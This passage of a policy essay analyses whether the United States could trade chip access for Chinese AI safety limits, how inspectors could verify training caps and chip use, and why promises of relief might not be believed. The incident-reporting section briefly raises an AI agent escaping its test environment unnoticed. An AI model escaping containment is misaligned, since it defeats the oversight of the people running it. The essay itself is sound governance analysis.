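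Grieco's own examples of side-payments mostly involve this kind of problem. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to join the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would have mainly funded industrial projects in Norway. The payments were meant for countries that might otherwise have gained too little. All of these countries were on friendly terms, but the examples show that a side-payment can reduce a difference in gains as well as create one.

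If both governments have the same k, the formula also gives the range of payments both would accept. These figures assume that the United States earns 1 no matter how many chips it sells.

| Fear of the rival (k) | Beijing accepts if the chips are worth more than | Washington accepts if they are worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 36 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 14.6 |

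Some payment is always acceptable to both countries, because chips worth 14 would give each a gain of 11. As fear grows, the payment has to come closer to 14, but nobody can measure what chips are worth to China to the nearest unit. With k at 5, Beijing might value a shipment at 12 and reject it as too little, while Washington values the same shipment at 17 and rejects it as too much.

Naval powers faced a similar problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as the United States or Britain. Japan had asked for seven-tenths but accepted less, partly because the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. This promise made Japan safer near home without giving it any ships. By the 1930s Japan wanted parity, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the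 treaty.

The closest equivalent for AI might be a promise that American labs won't build something China particularly fears, such as a model designed to break into its networks. This would reduce the danger to China without adding to its compute. But China would still be in second place, and if its government came to resent that as much as Japan's did, it might accept the deal only until it thought it could do better.

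## Whether compliance could be checked

A large training run is much harder to see than the battleships that signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty could count in one another's fleets. From outside, all that shows is a building that uses a lot of electricity, and the chips inside do mostly the same arithmetic whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. David Sacks treats this difficulty as decisive. According to the Associated Press, he argued that Washington could check Soviet promises during the Cold War, but that with China and AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

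Sacks's case is stronger against a cap on training than against lighter limits. It also depends on how certain detection has to be.

### How certain does detection have to be?

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. A government that is thinking about cheating will compare what it would gain with what it might lose, so it keeps to the agreement if

chance of detection × benefits then lost ≥ gain from cheating.

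Suppose China could gain 5 by cheating but would lose 20 in future benefits if caught. A 25% chance of detection is then enough to offset the gain, because 0.25 × 20 = 5. Several weak checks can reach that level together. Three methods that each have a 10% chance of exposing a violation have a combined chance of 27%, provided they fail independently.

False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If China had a 10% chance of losing the benefits even when it complied, cheating would add less to its risk, and the chance of detection would have to be 35%. The chance needed also rises with the value of a secret model. If Beijing thought one would be worth 50, even certain detection wouldn't deter it, because the benefits it would lose are worth only 20. Detection would still help the United States in that case, since American labs could stop holding back, perhaps before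 the Chinese lab had finished.

### Incident reports and safety tests

A government usually gains little by hiding an AI incident. If concealment were worth 0.5 to China, a 2.5% chance of detection would outweigh that gain. The victims of an attack on outside systems would often notice it themselves. An agent's escape from its test environment is harder to detect if it harmed nobody, because the only evidence may be in the lab's logs and its employees' memories.

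Whistleblowers and interviews are the main ways to find out about such cases. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include both among six "layers" of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a concealed incident might also be prosecuted for revealing state secrets.

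Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts in the two governments share safety information regularly, without either side giving anything up in return. Under that arrangement, an incomplete report does the other side little harm. But if Washington paid for the reports, it would have to ask whether it was getting all of them.

Sacks's objection is weakest for tests of open-weight models, which many Chinese labs publish. An American institute could download a model on the day of its release, repeat the tests and compare the scores without Beijing's permission. But it would catch a dangerous model only after anyone could download it, and it would learn nothing about models that labs kept for themselves.

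For a closed model, inspectors have to know that the lab released the same model it tested. They could compare a fingerprint of each, a short number computed from all the weights that changes if any weight does. The test could run in a sealed-off part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, so neither would have to reveal its secrets to the other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. An authentic score also doesn't show that the test measures the right danger, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

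An evaluator working inside the lab would see much more. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as the most obvious way to check a slowdown. They would have access to unreleased models, logs and internal messages, and could investigate incidents. Embedding evaluators needs little new technology, and Anthropic has already promised to accept them.

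It would be hard to find evaluators whom both governments would accept. American officials would have little trust in evaluators employed by the Chinese state, and Beijing would see an American reading DeepSeek's internal messages as a spy. OpenAI would likewise suspect a Chinese evaluator of spying. For code inspections, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live on site and have limited communication with their home country.

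### Checking a cap on training

To check compliance with a cap, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart would start by tracking chips instead of looking for data centres, because data centres are easy to hide and several small ones can work together as one. Each country would declare its AI data centres and list the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check that a random sample of the listed chips was there, and install cameras to detect any removals. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so tracking new ones is comparatively easy. But millions of chips are already in use, and as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has kept a central list.

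Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because letting inspectors read the code would expose some of a lab's most valuable secrets. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would show that a country was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, its researchers Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined how to verify several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

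One way to check a training run is to repeat parts of it. The lab saves its model at regular points during training and records everything needed to repeat the steps between them. Inspectors choose some of these stretches at random and repeat them to see whether they get the same result. If a tenth of the stretches were falsely recorded, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 88% of the time. But the inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the model's weights, and building one would be difficult.

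Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, while chips running a finished model mostly send out text. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with only a slow link between groups. If each exchange of corrections came to 200 gigabytes and the link carried 10 megabytes a second, one exchange would take more than five hours, and a training run with 10,000 exchanges would take over six years.

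Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods if the world needs verification soon, because it works with existing chips and nobody has to see any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow such limits. The limits would stop working if labs learned to train with far fewer exchanges. If the run in the example needed only 100 exchanges, the transfers would take 23 days.

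A power meter could provide some evidence, but a lab could easily make training look like ordinary use by slowing it down by perhaps 20%. Inspectors would do better to read the code while the lab ran an approved model, and to record the pattern of power use and network traffic. They would then need to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

Finally, inspectors could add up all the work a data centre had declared and check whether enough chip time was left over for a forbidden run. This total would be inexact because labs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A lab that claimed this repetition without doing it could hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

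Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to make the main methods ready.

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspectors' counts | Where the declared chips are | Misses undeclared chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Construction of data centres and power plants | Can't tell AI data centres from others | Under 1 year |
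| Limits on links between chips | That the chips can't easily join a large training run | Labs may learn to train with slow links | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates and fences | Whether chips enter or leave a site | Works only at known sites | Under 2 years |
| Patterns of power and network use | Whether the chips are doing approved work | Inspectors must first see the code | Under 2 years |
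| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Someone who steals a chip's key can fake them | 2–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether a declared run really happened | Needs a data centre both sides trust | 1–5 years |
| Secure device beside each chip | What the chip is computing | Needs mass production and a maker both sides trust | 2–5 years |

They rated the feasibility of the last two methods as medium and the others as high. These estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political support, so the passing of two years doesn't necessarily mean that a method is ready. In September 2026 Singer still called the science of verification "nascent". Baker and colleagues expect that governments will be able to get around devices on chips, and devices attached to them, until researchers make substantial progress.

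Most of these methods also work only at sites inspectors know about. Suppose China accepted a cap of 10²⁶ operations, then secretly did another run of that size on Huawei chips. If each chip performed 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would take about 43,000 chips three months. Those chips would be only 7 or 8% of the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026.

Scher and Thiergart think that looking for secret data centres may be effective if the violation requires more than 50,000 chips in one place, so a single site with 43,000 would be a borderline case. Nine sites with about 5,000 each would be much harder to find, if the lab could train one model across them. Satellites might notice the cooling equipment, and spies might recruit an employee. American intelligence agencies could do this without Beijing's permission. Scientists in South Korea and Japan also measured China's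 CFC-11 emissions from abroad, but they could sample gas that drifted across the border, and a training run doesn't release any.

Sacks is therefore largely right that Washington couldn't reliably check a cap today without China's help. With inspectors inside Chinese data centres, it could check a lot with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart think more access can often make up for immature technology. An agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, a rule Baker and colleagues compare to practice in nuclear non-proliferation. But Washington would presumably have to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres in return.

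### Could the payment carry its own monitor?

If the United States paid in chips, it could fit them with devices that report back. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could sell more.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common way of locating a chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but nobody can make it seem nearer without copying its secret key and answering from another machine.

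Checking where chips are is useful against smuggling but wouldn't help much with a training cap, because the US government would already know that the chips were in China and would want to know what the labs were training on them.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software records where AI chips are, how hard they are working, how much power they use and how much data they exchange, Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. These measurements could help reveal a large training run. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install it.

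But the customer installs and runs the software, so a determined government could probably feed it false readings. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software's cryptographic check that a chip is genuine works on Blackwell chips and their successors, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

Beijing objected to devices that report a chip's location before anyone had offered them as part of a safety deal. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track advanced chips. On 23 July the White House published an AI Action Plan that supported exploring location checks. Eight days later China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts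 had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

Nvidia denied this and said that building in a "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. The regulator published no technical evidence with its notice, and it may have wanted a reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. The worry is still reasonable, because a device that told Washington what Chinese labs were computing would be a tool for espionage unless China had agreed to it. Some Americans share the concern about hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that required location checks could make American chips less secure.

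China might be more willing to accept a monitor it could take apart and examine. Both governments could vet the devices that Baker and colleagues describe, which sit outside the chips and intercept the data passing between them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that verification may be one of the more suitable areas for joint research, although a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built equipment. They mention the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force two years later.

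Monitors on supplied chips can't track the use of other chips. Only about a third of the AI chips delivered in China come from Nvidia, so most of the rest would have no American monitor. A lab could serve its customers with monitored Nvidia chips and use the freed-up Huawei chips for a forbidden run. To prevent that, China would have to let inspectors monitor its domestic chips too.

Smuggled chips would also escape the monitor. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by Transformer, says that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 chips, so four or five such shipments could supply the secret run described above. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that American prosecutors allege one network diverted about $510 million of servers to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also say the network used replica servers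 to deceive inspectors, which suggests that visual inspections may not give a reliable count of chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of this tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which has never required one particular technology. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that controlled the chips, or location signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown and let companies count some of their existing security practices toward compliance.

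The Senate then included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill. In November the Trump administration was discussing it with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last lawmaker who had to approve it did so, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a mechanism for tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

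The Chip Security Act could help a future agreement by reducing smuggling, and officials would learn how easily people can defeat location checks. But it is meant to keep chips out of China, not to monitor the ones China may buy. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same package, would also block Blackwells, so there would be fewer good chips to monitor. Beijing summoned Nvidia when the tracking requirement was only a proposal, and will probably trust American chips even less if the requirement becomes law.

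### Selling chips or renting them

The form of the payment affects how good the inspections have to be. Suppose again that the whole payment is worth 20 to China, but the United States has already delivered 15 of it in chips it can't recall. If inspectors detect cheating, China loses only the remaining 5, which equals its gain from cheating, so detection would have to be certain to deter it.

The comparison below spreads the payment of 20 over four years and keeps the gain from cheating at 5. It shows the chance of detection needed just after each year's chips arrive, or at the start of each year's rental.

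| Form of payment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold at the start | No chance is enough | No chance is enough | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |
| A quarter of the chips sold each year | 33% | 50% | 100% | No chance is enough |
| Compute rented each year | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

Renting compute works slightly better than selling chips in instalments, because it leaves China with one more year of benefits to lose if it is caught cheating. Both work less well towards the end of the deal, when China has little left to lose. The two governments could avoid this by extending the deal every year. If China always had four years of benefits ahead, the required chance of detection would stay at 25% for rented compute and 33% for instalments. If inspectors took a year to discover the cheating, renting would also require 33%, because China would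 already have used that year's compute.

Renting also makes detection more likely, because the cloud provider can see roughly how much training a customer does on its machines. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict these rentals. A data centre outside China needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already in place and that exporters need records of how data centres check their customers. Washington could still use the rule to support a deal, by licensing rentals to labs that accepted a cap and allowed the provider to report on their training.

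Without a licence, a lab could still use 750 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 in a little over four months. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that the Commerce Department previously said its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power. If a court agreed with that earlier view, Chinese labs could rent compute abroad without accepting any limits.

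If chips could be switched off remotely, selling them to China would be more like renting them out, because China could lose the use of chips it had already bought. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that run only with a current licence, which an international regulator would renew if the owner passed its checks. Beijing suspected that the H20 had a similar kill switch. Nvidia says its monitoring software can't disable a chip, which makes the software easier to accept but useless for cutting off access to chips already delivered. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would prevent Washington from shutting down Chinese labs on its own but would still leave Beijing buying chips that foreigners could turn off.

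## Whether promises of relief would be believed

If Beijing bought chips that foreigners could turn off, it would depend on their goodwill for years after the sale. Any deal that trades limits now for relief later has the same weakness. Once Chinese labs had cancelled their largest training runs and let inspectors in, Washington would have most of what it wanted and might be tempted to withhold the rest of the promised relief. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain if the promise were kept, but the side that makes it will later have a reason to break it, and the other side knows this.

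Suppose joining costs China 10 at the start, and Washington promises relief worth 4 a year for four years, or 16 in total. If Beijing sees a 30% chance each year, including the first, that Washington will stop for good, the promised relief is worth only about 7 to Beijing, so it refuses. It would accept only if it put the yearly risk below about 18%, so a deal could fail even if Washington intended to pay.

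The Multilateral Fund kept this risk fairly small. Governments set its budgets three years ahead, so a country could start converting factories with money already pledged. Recipients held half the seats on the Executive Committee, so the payers couldn't decide on their own that China had missed a limit and withhold its next instalment. The payers also had little to gain by stopping, since their contributions were small. By contrast, the US Commerce Department decides on chip licences, and China has no vote in its decisions.

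### Rules that a president can rewrite

The chip controls are regulations, which the Commerce Department can change without the usual period for public comment. Congress gave the president broad power over exports in a 2018 law. The November rule on overseas data centres took effect three days after its announcement. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies had 90 days from then to get a licence.

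A president can therefore offer relief without asking Congress, and he or his successor can withdraw it just as easily. Trump reversed his own ban on the H20 within about three months.

Even allies have had trouble relying on American chip policy. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, with South Korea in the top one. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and South Korea now faces new conditions, including investment in American data centres. Bauerle Danzman argues that every export is now subject to negotiation. If so, a Chinese lab could hardly plan a data centre on the assumption that it would get chip licences next year.

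In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But a cap on training would probably need to outlast Trump's presidency.

Officials can also delay carrying out a president's decisions. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* cites an Axios report that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and November 2026, but that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and his under secretary resisted. Bessent said publicly that his deputy at the Treasury had pushed for months to blacklist Megaspeed, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Commerce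 Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. It eventually issued the November rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

These quarrels are visible in China. Chen Hong, a Shanghai scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blamed the rule partly on "departmental power struggles". The delay helped Chinese buyers in this case, but an agency that disliked a safety deal could delay the licences instead. The Wire China reported in 2025 that tens of thousands of export applications were already stuck at the Commerce Department.

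### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They take control on 3 January. The outgoing Republican Congress is still finishing the annual defence bill. In early December, its leaders cleared three chip bills for inclusion (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but neither chamber had yet passed the final text.

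- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would make it permanent.
- The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and Washington would then apply its own controls to foreign companies. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, a softer rule than the ban in an earlier version.
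- The Chip Security Act would require the tracking or monitoring of exported chips.

The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, isn't in the package. Nvidia lobbied against it last year with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the defence bill. The GAIN AI Act's sponsor, Jim Banks, later co-sponsored the AI Overwatch Act.

The administration had not endorsed the three bills by mid-November, but The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres. If the defence bill failed, the next Congress would probably try again. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, strongly supports the chip restrictions.

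If the bills pass, a president will have less to offer. He could still license H200s, but to allow Blackwell sales during the ban he would first need Congress to change the law. Even the licences he can grant now hurt him politically. Lau and colleagues report that in November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

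Bans written into law can also last a long time. In 1998, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the export rules for weapons. The president regained the power to relax the satellite rule only in 2013, and Congress still kept the ban on exports to China. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 law argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts, and he opposes the three chip bills for the same reason.

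### The truce that expires on 10 January

The October 2025 trade truce between the United States and China is a working example of relief exchanged for relief. It was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The extension covers both the tariff relief and China's pause on additional rare-earth controls. China has separately suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

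The day after China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Beijing reserved the right to respond, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The two governments are negotiating a further extension.

Tariff relief is hard to rely on because a president can often replace one tariff with another. After the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, he imposed a temporary 10% duty under a different law. In July the United States added a 12.5% tariff on goods from 60 trading partners, including China, according to Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey*.

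The truce also included a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. China's foreign ministry said the November rule broke the two sides' consensus, while Washington presented it as closing a loophole. If a safety deal promised "no new controls" without defining them, the two governments would probably have the same argument again.

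### Controls for sale

Washington says the controls protect national security, but it has let Nvidia sell restricted chips in return for part of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that if a chip is too dangerous to sell, a 15% levy doesn't make it safer. It adds that Washington may now struggle to persuade allies to keep giving up sales to China. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

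A safety trade would also break Sullivan's rule, though its supporters could argue that limits on dangerous models serve security in a way that revenue doesn't. The sales for revenue show Beijing that Washington is willing to lift a control. But they also give Beijing reason to expect chips for few concessions, because Washington asked it for nothing in return for the H200.

### Why Washington doubts Beijing

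American critics say China has broken promises too. In 2015 Xi promised that China would not hack companies for commercial gain, and said it did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had reportedly put missiles on three of its artificial islands there. Beijing denies hacking companies and calls itself a victim of hacking. It also says that it has the right to defend its own territory in the Spratlys and that American naval patrols are militarising the area.

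Critics also cite the trade deal of January 2020, in which China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought none of the extra $200 billion. China's commerce ministry said it had tried to carry out the deal despite the pandemic, a global recession and disrupted supply chains. In September 2026 Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

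Trade figures can show whether China bought the soybeans, but Xi's remark about the islands was vague enough that people could dispute what counted as militarising them. China kept its commitments better on CFC plants, which it closed ahead of schedule under an agreement with yearly limits and outside checks, though illegal producers appeared later. This suggests that Washington should ask for numerical limits.

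### North Korea's freeze

The United States has several times offered adversaries benefits in return for limits on their nuclear programmes. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme under international inspection and eventually dismantle it. Washington promised to arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. Washington also promised to reduce trade barriers.

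North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years. The oil arrived, but often late, partly because Republicans who disliked the deal won Congress weeks after it was signed and were reluctant to fund it. Washington eased few trade restrictions before 2000. The international consortium in charge of the two reactors poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished either one.

Accounts differ on which side stopped keeping its promises first. The United States was years behind on the reactors, but North Korea had secretly been pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, despite an earlier promise that the Framework reaffirmed. American officials confronted North Korea about it in October 2002, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments the next month. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor, and in 2006 tested a nuclear weapon.

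The oil worked reasonably well as an instalment, but the reactors, the main benefit, were to come only at the end. Stopping the oil was also too blunt a penalty. It was meant to punish the enrichment, but it gave North Korea a reason to end the plutonium freeze, which was still working. An AI agreement could have smaller penalties, such as withholding three months of chips while the inspectors stayed.

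### Iran and the automatic penalty

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium. It also cut its enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300 and filled a reactor core with concrete. Inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and the main nuclear sanctions were lifted or suspended. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled. But many large banks avoided doing business with Iran because other American sanctions remained, so Iran gained less than it had hoped.

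Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran to be within the deal's limits. He could do this alone because Barack Obama had not made the deal a treaty and had used waivers to suspend the main sanctions laws, which Congress had not repealed. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages.

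The Iran nuclear deal had an automatic penalty for Iranian violations, called snapback. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025 over Chinese and Russian objections, and the sanctions returned the next month.

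The United States faced no similar penalty. When it left, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying. Chinese diplomats know this history because China helped negotiate the deal. A chip agreement could protect both sides by borrowing from the Montreal Protocol, which let a developing country seek protection if promised money didn't arrive. If Washington failed to deliver licensed chips by a set date, China's cap on training could rise by an agreed amount until the chips arrived.

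### Steps, escrow and law

The two governments could also proceed in small steps. In the earlier example, China refused a deal that would have cost it 10 at the start because it saw a 30% risk each year that the relief would stop. Suppose the limits instead cost 2.5 a year and China could drop them whenever the relief stopped. Each year it would then expect relief worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, slightly more than the cost, so it could accept despite the same distrust.

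Safety tests are easy to divide into short steps, each exchanged for some relief. Washington could license a batch of H200s for each quarter in which Chinese labs accepted outside tests. A training cap is harder to divide, because a lab that loses its researchers during a pause may need years to replace them. Short steps also give companies little reason to build data centres that take years to pay for themselves.

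China's control over minerals may make small steps safer for Beijing, since it can retaliate if the relief stops. The threat of retaliation restrained Washington for a while but didn't prevent the November rule.

A third party could hold the benefits. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank at the Bank of England. Algeria certified that the money was there, and Iran released 52 American hostages. But that was a single exchange, and neither side had to keep complying for years.

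Iran benefited less from a later arrangement. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian money moved from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to keep Iran from using the money. The United States could similarly cut off Chinese labs' access to chips in a neutral country's data centre, because American export rules apply to the chips there too.

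A treaty would be harder to get and still wouldn't be permanent. It needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so if all 100 voted, it would need 11 Republicans even with all 56 Democrats in favour. Presidents can leave treaties, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

A statute could bind a president more tightly. Congress could order the Commerce Department to license a set number of chips each year for as long as inspectors certified that China was keeping to its limits. A later president couldn't lawfully stop the licences unless Congress changed the law. China couldn't give Washington an equivalent reassurance, because the Communist Party controls its legislature and courts. The United States would still depend on inspections and its ability to withhold the next batch of chips.

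Both parties back new bans, so Congress is very unlikely to require chip sales to China any time soon. It might more plausibly pass a ban that the president could suspend if inspectors certified Chinese compliance. He could then promise relief and provide it while in office, but his successor could still reverse it.
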